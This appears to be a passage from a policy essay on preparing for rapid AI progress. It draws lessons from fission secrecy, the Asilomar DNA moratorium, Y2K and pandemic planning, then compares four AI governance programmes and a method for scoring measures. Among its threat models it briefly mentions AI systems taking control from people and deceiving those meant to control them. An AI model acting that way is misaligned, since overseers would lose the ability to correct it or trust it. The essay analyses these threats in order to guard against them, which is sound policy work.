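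A secret patent could not stop other physicists from making the same discovery, so in 1935 Szilárd proposed that they share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

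Szilárd eventually gave up too. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls writing to the British Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that scientists in Germany had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal. Although he had foreseen the danger years in advance, he now had only weeks to organize a response.

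By then Szilárd was in New York, where he sent word to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that the possibility of a chain reaction should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He considered the possibility remote, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilárd wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilárd meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

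In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilárd and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay publication, and their circle drew up a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate, and the organizers brought in the editor of the main American physics journal.

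The plan failed because of one laboratory in Paris. In February Szilárd had written to its head, Frédéric Joliot, that he might later send a cable about secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and they published their own discovery of the neutrons. The proposal reached them two weeks later. They turned it down because they disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They also needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power, and a mistaken press report had convinced them that the Americans had already revealed the secret.

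On 22 April the French published an estimate that each split nucleus releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. That spring Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Szilárd asked him not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but his department head took Szilárd's side. German scientists later measured the same quantity wrongly and gave up on carbon. They tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. In June the physicist Gregory Breit began asking American journals to send him all papers on fission before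 printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled which of these papers the journals published, without government help.

Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. According to MIRI, Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Even on the more favourable view, secrecy only affected who got the bomb first. It was never meant to prevent the bomb, and Szilárd pressed the American government to support the research.

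### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The next step might have put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A younger researcher, Robert Pollack, phoned to object, and Berg postponed the work. Two years later other scientists found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments until scientists could meet to discuss them. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everyone complied.

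About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, as Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, each adding to the one before:

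- Minimal risk: researchers wear laboratory coats, disinfect contaminated material, and don't eat or smoke in the laboratory.
- Low risk: they stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and use safety cabinets for work that could release droplets.
- Moderate risk: they wear gloves, keep the air pressure low so that air flows into the room instead of out, and use only organisms that multiply poorly outside a laboratory.
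- High risk: they work behind air locks, shower on leaving, and treat the exhaust air and waste.

A few experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level, including those that used toxin genes or DNA from highly infectious germs. The organizers wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. By 2015 the rules placed few limits on research.

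Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. The decision to pause may still have been right, as with other false alarms. The pause held up three types of experiment for about seven months. The conference also improved general laboratory safety. This was badly needed because many researchers had come from other fields and never learned to handle germs properly.

Nobody knows how well the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, until safety measures halve the chance of escape. The measures prevent half the harm if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilization, they delay the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. Grace is also unsure whether the scientists would have shut down a large area of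 research on moderate evidence of danger, since they wanted to get on with their experiments and avoid outside regulation.

The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. They feared an alarmist reaction and argued that an international treaty already covered the subject (South Seattle Emerald, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, 2025). But that treaty took effect only on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). The Soviet Union joined it and then spent years secretly using genetic engineering to develop weapons. The omission may have done less damage than this suggests. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than artificial ones. Even so, a conference that considers only accidents can't show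 whether a technology is safe from deliberate misuse.

Other critics object that scientists made the decisions without the public. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote Baltimore as saying in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a letter in which Kenneth Quade, a Wisconsin man, reminded Berg shortly before the conference that prominent scientists had called for public discussion of the ethics of genetic engineering.

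The public got involved anyway. Congress and several states debated bills, opponents asked courts to forbid the research, and the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban. Fredrickson writes that it took about five years to repair relations. Berg believed scientists had won public trust by raising the dangers themselves. Both may be right, since the conflict might have been worse if outsiders had discovered the risks first.

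### The Year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers often stored only the last two digits of a year, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. A payroll or pension program might then calculate that someone born in 1940 was minus 40 years old. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, nearly 30 years ahead, but most organizations did little until the mid-1990s, when about five years were left.

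By the end, however, they knew the cause and date of the failures they were preparing for, and anyone could test a computer by setting its clock forward. Some failures also came early. In 1997 a food shop in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed whenever a customer used a credit card that expired in 2000. Programmers could rewrite years with four digits or use a cheaper fix called windowing, in which the computer reads two-digit years such as 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Windowing only postponed the problem, and some systems that used it failed in January 2020.

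The consulting firm Gartner estimated that the repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. These estimates are rough, partly because many companies replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon had trouble processing data from spy satellites for a few days. In England, a date error led a laboratory in Sheffield to send 154 pregnant women the wrong Down's syndrome test results. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or consultants and the press had exaggerated the danger.

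Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin think much of the money was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had no more trouble. Many small businesses and schools that had repaired little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that countries starting late could use software and equipment that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Some of those countries also relied less on old, custom-made programs.

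A quiet New Year in a country that repaired its computers is almost no evidence about whether the repairs were needed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that unrepaired computers would have caused serious disruption. Suppose also that repairs had a 95 per cent chance of preventing trouble if the danger was real, and that a quiet New Year was 99 per cent likely if it was not. After a quiet New Year, this person should lower the probability that the danger was real from 50 per cent to 49.

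A country that repaired nothing would provide much better evidence. If a real danger left such a country only a 20 per cent chance of a quiet New Year, a quiet one would lower the probability that the danger was real to about 17 per cent. No country did this, because even those that spent little made some repairs and bought software that others had fixed. The experience of these low-spending countries is still evidence against the more extreme predictions. Tests showed that some important programs would have failed, so repairing them was worthwhile. For less important equipment, many organizations could probably have waited to see what broke.

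### Pandemic plans before 2020

Public health experts had warned of a severe pandemic for decades. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X", meaning a disease caused by a germ that nobody had yet identified, to its list of research priorities. In September 2019 an expert board set up by the WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The experts forecast the kind of event well, but they gave no date and could not name the virus.

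In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent and handle an outbreak. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second. South Korea was 9th and New Zealand 35th. By the end of 2021 the United States had reported about 2,500 deaths from covid-19 per million people and Britain about 2,200. South Korea had reported about 110 and New Zealand about 10.

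The index mostly measured things such as laboratories, laws and written plans, not whether leaders would act quickly or people would follow their advice, which it could not measure. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another, but no clear link between infections and preparedness scores.

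Comparing raw death counts makes the index look somewhat worse than it was, though, because rich countries tend to have more old people, who were most at risk, and to count deaths more completely. When Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for both, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, although the United States remained a striking exception. New Zealand also benefited from being a remote island country that could close its borders. The plans probably helped on average, but the ranking was a poor guide to how any one country would do.

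Earlier vaccine research was more clearly useful. After outbreaks of two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, scientists worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Others spent years developing vaccines made from messenger RNA, which can be redesigned quickly for a new virus. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorized a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine, for mumps, was about four years.

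Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use. Earlier research on SARS, MERS and messenger RNA accounts for only part of this. Chinese companies also had vaccines in use by the end of 2020, made from killed virus, a decades-old method, though these generally gave weaker protection. Without the earlier research, the world would probably still have had vaccines, but they would have been less effective or arrived later.

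### Conditions that helped

| | Chain-reaction secrecy | Recombinant DNA | Year 2000 problem | Pandemic plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 11 years before the first bomb | Very little, since the experiments were ready to run | Nearly 30 years | Decades |
| Specific forecast | From 1939 | Partly | Yes | Only the kind of event |
| Few people had to agree | Yes | Yes | No, but each could act alone | For vaccines, not for controlling outbreaks |
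| Checkable remedy | No | Partly | Yes | For vaccines, not for plans |
| Fixed date | No | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Failed in 1939, worked in 1940 | Pause held, but the danger was not real | Little disruption, for disputed reasons | Plans disappointed, vaccines worked |

A long warning did not help much by itself. Szilárd, the owners of old computers and the pandemic planners all had years of notice, but most of the useful work came late or depended on something else.

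The forecast of a fast transition driven by AI is fairly specific about the cause. People can define the main event, such as AI doing nearly all the research at a leading company, and measure how close it is. The forecast is much less specific about the harm that would follow, and in this respect it is more like the warnings about Disease X than those about the Year 2000 problem.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, which is an advantage. Physicists also had few actors in 1939, but one laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat their effort. AI companies also face far stronger commercial pressure than the biologists of 1974, who gave up some months of research. South Seattle Emerald doubts that even biologists could repeat Asilomar today, because so many of them now have money at stake and keep their work from competitors. The biologists also depended on public funders,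 who could enforce the rules by withholding grants. AI companies mostly use private money, so governments would need another way to apply pressure, such as controlling the supply of chips.

No remedy for the most serious dangers can be checked. A bank preparing its software for the year 2000 could test it by setting the clock forward, but nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet. Some smaller measures are easy to check. For example, a company can hire experts to try to steal its models, and a government can find out whether its inspectors are getting the access they were promised.

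People preparing for a fast transition also have no fixed date to work toward, since the forecasts are decades apart. With the Year 2000 repairs, the deadline made it hard for managers to keep postponing the work, and they knew when they could stop paying for it.

The cases also differ in who benefited from the precautions. A company that repaired its computers protected itself, whatever its competitors did. A physicist who withheld a paper gave up credit for a discovery, while the benefit went to everyone. Companies have some reason to secure their own AI models without being forced, since doing so is more like repairing computers. Pacing is more like withholding a paper, so it will probably need an agreement that companies or governments can enforce.

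In 2015 Grace compared Asilomar with the AI safety work of the time and found two large differences. AI safety researchers were preparing for events more than 15 years away, while the biologists at Asilomar were dealing with experiments they could already do. Prominent biologists also led the Asilomar effort, but few AI researchers were leading work on AI risk. Both differences are now much smaller. Some forecasters expect those events within a few years, and many leading AI researchers have publicly warned of the danger.

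### How much four cases can prove

These four cases are famous, which makes them atypical. People remember a warning if a disaster followed or if preparing for it was expensive. They forget most warnings that everyone ignored and that came to nothing, so a list of well-known cases has too few false alarms. It probably also has too few successes, because a danger that someone removed early and cheaply never becomes news.

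Even if chosen at random, four attempts would be too few to give a useful estimate of how often such attempts succeed. If two of the four had worked, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall success rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. AI Impacts has tried to collect more examples of people acting early on a new risk. So far it has assessed how well each case fits that description, and has left for later whether the attempts succeeded.

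People who prepare can make their efforts easier to judge by recording the faults they find. A bank that listed every program that failed when it set the clock forward could show in January 2000 what its repairs had prevented. AI companies and inspectors could keep similar records of dangerous behaviour that they found in testing and corrected before release. If nothing then went wrong, people would have better evidence about whether the precautions were the reason.

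## Choosing what to prepare in advance

### Collingridge's dilemma

People who prepare for a technology years ahead have to choose their measures before they know what it will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

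*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology's effects are hard to know early on because the technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built it into products and used it on a large scale. By then, other things depend on it. For example, a city that grew up around cars can't give them up without also changing its roads, its shops and where people live.

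Faster change would make the dilemma worse. Suppose a technology's harms take three years to become clear, and the technology takes ten years to become so entrenched that it is very hard to change. That leaves people seven years to fix the harms they have found. If adoption became ten times as fast, entrenchment would take only one year. Some harms would also appear sooner, but others depend on how quickly children grow up or courts decide cases, and might still take three years. Those harms would become clear two years after the technology had become very hard to change.

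MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

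Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. They can do this by keeping several technical options available, choosing systems that still work when something goes wrong, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. For example, a hospital could keep enough trained staff to operate without its AI system, so that it could stay open if the system proved unsafe and had to be switched off.

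This advice works only if people notice a mistake while they can still correct it. The release of a deadly engineered virus might be impossible to undo, so it would make sense to take expensive precautions before anyone had proof of the danger.

### Foresight, public engagement and work inside the laboratory

Anticipatory governance means building the ability to foresee, discuss and steer a technology before its effects are settled. The political scientist David Guston divides it into three parts:

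- Foresight means working through several plausible futures, without trying to predict which one will happen.
- Public engagement means asking people outside the field what they want from the technology and what worries them, while their answers can still make a difference.
- Integration means having social scientists and ethicists work alongside researchers, so that questions about the effects can change the research itself.

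Each part is of little use without the others. A company might foresee that its research system could help criminals break into banks, but this helps nobody unless its engineers hear about the risk and change the design. Engineers working without public engagement may fix the problems that worry them but overlook other people's concerns.

This approach does not depend on an accurate forecast. Genus and Stirling connect it with advice from Nordmann, the critic of "if and then" arguments, who recommends looking for alternative scenarios and technical options instead of seeking complete knowledge of the future.

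They also describe how it can fail. Public consultations often have little influence because officials or companies have already made the important decisions. The organizers then ask the public how to introduce a technology, even though the public might have preferred a different one. If a government asks parents about AI tutors after signing a ten-year contract for them, the parents can probably change only the details. Genus and Stirling think the field pays too little attention to who holds power and who has to answer for the results.

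### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse help with a different decision, which is what to work on first. They list ten groups of "grand challenges" that a fast transition could bring:

- AI systems might take control away from people.
- New weapons might include engineered diseases and swarms of drones. The authors calculate that one armed, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.
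- A few people might gain nearly all power, for instance through robot armies that never disobey.
- A government might make its values permanent by staffing its offices with copies of a perfectly loyal AI system.
- Lawmakers will need rules for AI agents, and may have to decide whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration.
- Countries and companies might race to claim resources in space.
- Competition might reward whoever is most reckless.
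- Mass persuasion by AI might damage public debate.
- People might miss great benefits, such as widely shared wealth.
- There will probably be problems nobody has thought of.

A grand challenge is a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Nobody can measure that, so the list is a set of judgements about what is important. Some of the items sound remote from present politics. The case for including them is that a fast transition would make distant problems urgent.

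Much of this work might be better left to future AI. If AI systems one day do 20 times as much research a year as people do now, they will need only six months to solve a problem that would take people ten years. Solving it in advance would save only those six months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether a problem can wait until AI is capable and trustworthy enough to help. It can't if it will arrive before then, or if the chance to act will disappear before then. They say the chance might disappear because some solutions take a long time to put in place. Early decisions can also set lasting precedents, as the internet's early technical standards and laws did. And people may find it easier to agree on fair rules while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

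Agreements to share power are an example of an opportunity that may disappear. Suppose two countries are developing advanced AI, and the one that develops it first will get 90 per cent of the world's power and the other 10 per cent. If they have equal chances, each can expect 50 per cent on average, so a country that dislikes risk should prefer a guaranteed half. If one of them later becomes 95 per cent likely to win, its expected share rises to 86 per cent (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10), and it has little reason to accept half. A superintelligent adviser could draft an excellent agreement at that point, but the leading country would no longer want to sign it.

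The chance to reach an agreement might last longer if cooperation made both countries much richer. If cooperation doubled the total they shared, half would be worth 100 on the same scale, more than the 86 the leader could expect from winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument, but it holds only if the leader believes the gains are real and trusts its rival to keep the agreement.

Agreements between countries are also difficult to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could eventually make them binding, for example by restricting what each country's automated army can do. But this technology may arrive only after the countries have lost interest in an equal agreement, so an early agreement needs some protection that works without the technology. One possibility is to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, so that the eventual leader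 still depends on the others.

Finding cures for most diseases early does little to prepare for a fast transition. A treatment discovered in 2040 would work as well as the same treatment discovered in 2032, no rival would have a reason to block it, and better AI would make it easier to discover. This isn't a reason to stop medical research, because people who are ill now can't wait.

The test gives a different result for the approval of new medicines. In 2020, American regulators met to discuss Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the rules required 15 days' public notice. If AI proposed thousands of promising drugs, such delays could do much more harm, and changing the rules or building more places to run trials would take years. Preparations for testing drugs would therefore need to start early, even though the search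 for them could wait.

Leaving a problem to future AI also carries the risk that trustworthy AI won't exist. Researchers can't leave the problem of making AI trustworthy to systems they don't yet trust unless they have some way of checking the answers. If the forecast of a fast transition is wrong, help may not come for decades, which would be bad for any problem that gets worse each year.

### Four programmes for preparing

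MacAskill and Moorhouse favour preparing broadly. Besides spreading out chips and data centres, they want more responsible and accountable people in charge of AI companies and governments, AI tools that improve forecasting and negotiation, and fewer unnecessary obstacles to using AI in government. They would also start designing institutions to deal with the rights of AI systems and claims in space, and teach decision-makers about the challenges before a crisis.

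Their programme faces Collingridge's dilemma. They want to act early on some issues because early decisions last, but this means early mistakes would last too. For example, they point out that giving each copy of an AI system one vote would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Scientists don't know whether any AI system is conscious, so a permanent law on AI rights could grant far too many rights or far too few. It would be safer to fund research on AI consciousness and draft several possible laws.

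The American research institute RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open. In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen describes seven possible strategies, each of which relies on unsettled assumptions. They include leading the world and holding rivals back, developing superintelligence jointly with China, halting development worldwide, and letting companies go as fast as they can. The most extreme is a last resort in which some people survive in protected settlements. He argues that committing to any one of them too early or too late would rule out others.

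Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the five questions on which the choice depends.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Strategies that build and use it look better | Restrain it, or protect people from it |
| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperation becomes possible | Only coercion could restrain development |
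| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can a government stop rival programmes? | It can threaten to do so | Others can press ahead regardless |

A strategy that depends on several of these answers being right is less likely to succeed than it may seem. If it rests on three independent assumptions, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 per cent.

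RAND's alternative has four parts. The United States would make society better able to live with advanced AI, develop ways to verify agreements and track AI programmes at home and abroad, modernize its security agencies, and help citizens, companies and officials respond to a crisis. The first two parts correspond to the two prerequisites for benefiting from AI that *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies. People must keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival countries must have stable enough relations to make that possible.

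Keeping options open is expensive, as Clark emphasizes. He thinks current American strategy is mostly to accelerate, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies accelerating AI development. Some options also interfere with others. If the United States prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes, China may be less willing to join it in developing AI safely.

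*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, sets out a more specific plan. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, a year before AI companies would otherwise have fully automated their research. Countries then delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The name, borrowed from nuclear deterrence, implies that a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its AI chips.

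The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its members expect companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and they don't expect people to stay in control if the race continues. Their plan depends on an unusual degree of cooperation between two rivals. Publishing all AI research would make it harder to hide a dangerous project, but would also give useful information to anyone running one in secret.

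The fourth programme comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that such drastic measures are necessary. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this requires neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic policies. A summary of the essay lists some ways of doing this, including audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs for its task.

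In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He recommends resilience measures, which help society absorb many kinds of shock, and policies that spread the use of AI. His programme is weakest if AI becomes dangerous before society has built those defences, or if a system can deceive the people meant to control it.

| Programme | Aim | Main measures | What it assumes | Main weakness |
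|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: broad preparedness | Handle many challenges well, not only AI takeover | Spread out chips, design institutions, build tools for better decisions | Fast change, with future AI able to help on some problems | Covers so much that priorities are unclear, and early rules may be wrong |
| RAND: freedom of action | Keep American advantage and human control | Track AI, verify agreements, modernize agencies, prepare for crises | The main uncertainties will last for some time | Expensive, and some options expire or conflict |
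| AI Futures Project: Plan A | Reach superintelligence slowly and safely | US–China agreement, public research, delay to 2040 | Danger is close and rivals can verify restraint | Needs cooperation on a scale that may be impossible |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: normal technology | Benefit from AI while keeping it under control | Resilience measures and wider use | Adoption is slow and ordinary controls keep working | May leave too little time if danger comes suddenly |

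### What the programmes' supporters say to each other

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI can change the world. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains that Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. For AI, these mean developing new models, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. A company may release a better model every few months, but a hospital still has to choose a product, train its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulator. Factory owners likewise needed about forty years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

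MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think regulation would hold back AI-driven industry for long. If a few countries allowed robots to build factories at full speed, the others would come under great economic and military pressure to follow. They are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly new technology gets adopted. They accept that a century of technological progress could take much longer than ten years to spread through the economy, and they don't claim that average incomes would double within the decade.

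Slow adoption by hospitals would also do little to slow AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory the day training finishes, without waiting for customers or most regulators. Its research is still limited by factors that economists and forecasters already debate, such as the shortage of computing power for experiments. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence against sudden changes in most jobs, but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion.

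Criminals can use AI before the rest of society adopts it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to a critic called Thompson, acknowledges that many readers accept its economic argument but not its safety argument. It explains that the two are separate, because the prediction about jobs relies on slow adoption while the case for managing misuse relies on resilience.

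That reply calls nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one thief copies a model, the protection is gone. Resilience puts defences in many places. If restricting access stopped 90 per cent of attacks, 10 per cent would get through, whereas three independent defences that each stopped only 60 per cent would let through about 6 per cent (0.4³). The advantage disappears if the same trick defeats all three, and even 6 per cent is far too many if a single attack could kill millions of people.

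Plan A spreads research to dozens of companies and mainly limits how fast they go, so it is not nonproliferation in the usual sense. But inspections and control over chips would still be chokepoints, and the plan might collapse if one government found a way around them. Members of the AI Futures Project challenge their critics in return, saying that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. A supporter of resilience could respond by describing which defences would exist in 2030, who would pay for them and what would happen when an attack came.

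Writing such a story can reveal gaps in a plan, but it can't show that the plan will probably work, because every extra detail is one more thing that has to go right. RAND's supporters could raise this objection to Plan A, which requires danger to be close, countries to agree on restraint and inspectors to detect cheating. The AI Futures Project could answer that in its scenario the decisive agreement comes only a year before full automation, so a government still keeping its options open in 2030 would have lost its best option. RAND accepts that acting too late also removes options. Both would still want to start early on ways to verify an agreement.

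They differ more on what the effort is for. RAND wants to secure an American advantage as well as human survival, while MacAskill and Moorhouse consider lasting dominance by any one country a danger. The AI Futures Project shares this concern and thinks that even if a company kept its AI under control, a tiny group might end up commanding the world's only superintelligent systems. Having many companies advance together is meant to prevent that.

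MacAskill and Moorhouse would add that more time and safer AI don't by themselves settle who owns resources in space or what rights an AI system should have. The AI Futures Project could reply that without a slowdown, nobody will have time to settle these questions. The two arguments are compatible, because people could use some of the years gained by a delay to work on institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor heavy government investment in resilience, although critics sometimes read them as recommending inaction. They warn that governments that fail to make this investment may later have to take more burdensome and less effective measures. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they oppose only AI safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Their argument is compatible with laws on deepfakes, lost jobs and other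 present harms.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about resilience. It criticizes the American "wait-and-see approach" to AI and makes the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover the central goal of policy. People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on some measures.

### Scoring a measure before paying for it

A government, company or foundation can compare measures using the points on which these programmes agree and disagree. It should first set aside any that can safely wait for better AI. It can then score the rest from 0 to 3 on four questions.

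| Question | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How much is it worth if the forecast is wrong? | Nothing | Other benefits cover the whole cost |
| How long is the lead time? | Shorter than the likely warning | Many years longer than the likely warning |
| How easily can people reverse it? | They can't | Within months and at little cost |
| Does it avoid concentrating power? | One body gains control that nobody can check | Power stays as widely spread as before, or spreads further |

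In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) recommend starting with "no-regret steps". A measure that scores 3 on the first question is close to one, so hardly any evidence that a fast transition is likely is needed to justify it. If a measure scores 0, its benefits in a fast transition must justify its whole cost, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

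When to start a measure depends partly on how long it takes. With two years' warning, people can prepare a one-year measure on paper and wait, but they can't do that with the six-year inspection system described earlier. Splitting a slow measure often helps, because the parts that take longest can start early while the most expensive ones wait.

A few measures are valuable only if they are hard to reverse. For example, a power-sharing treaty would offer little protection if any country could leave overnight. Negotiators could make the treaty's basic promise hard to abandon but keep technical details, such as which chips inspectors count, easy to revise.

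Adding up the four scores would be a mistake, because a measure's usefulness could then offset the danger of giving one person unchecked power. A measure that scores 0 on the last question should go back for redesign, whatever its other scores.

The table applies the method to three measures. The scores are rough judgements and assume two years' warning.

| Measure | Value if the forecast is wrong | Lead time | Reversibility | Avoids concentrating power | Decision |
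|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against pandemics | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Start now |
| Inspection system for AI chips | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Start research and training now |
| Law allowing only three companies to build the most capable AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Redesign |

The pandemic defences would include stocks of protective equipment, far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and laboratories that look for new germs, all of which MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. The defences would be useful against natural diseases even if AI progress stopped. Manufacturing and installing the equipment would take several years, but a government could stop at any time and keep what it had bought. The laboratories would need limits on the personal data they collect, or their score for power would fall.

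An inspection system for AI chips would have fewer other uses, though it might help enforce export controls. It scores 3 on lead time because engineers have to invent reliable methods, rival governments have to trust those methods, and inspectors need training. Together these steps could easily take six years. Research and training are easy to stop, but compulsory devices inside chips would be harder to remove and would give a lot of power to whoever controlled them. Governments should therefore not require these devices until they have agreed on joint control.

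The law limiting advanced AI to three companies might reduce theft and careless use. Legislators could probably pass it within the warning period if they had a draft ready. But once it was in force, the three companies would have strong reasons to defend their privilege, and their former competitors might no longer exist. Legislators could improve the law by licensing any company that met published safety standards, letting courts review refusals, and making the law expire after two years unless renewed. These changes might raise its score for power from 0 to 2 and for reversibility from 1 to 2.

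People with different forecasts will disagree about some of these scores. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might expect ten years' warning, which would cut the lead-time score for chip inspections to 0 and make it reasonable to wait. Someone who expects only six months would raise the lead-time scores of the other two measures and might want the licensing law immediately. Neither change much affects the case for the pandemic defences, because they would be worth paying for anyway. A shorter warning would not make the original licensing law safer, because three companies with unchecked control over the most capable AI would be at least as dangerous in a fast transition as in a slow one.

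## Setting warning signs and agreed responses

### What a delay costs

If a government waits for clear signs of danger before drafting a law, the law may come too late. Suppose a worrying AI ability doubles every 4 months, which is about how fast the length of tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling. If the law takes 18 months to pass and come into force, the ability will have doubled four and a half times by then, making it about 23 times as great.

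An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a delay of *T* months.

| Delay | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold | 512-fold |

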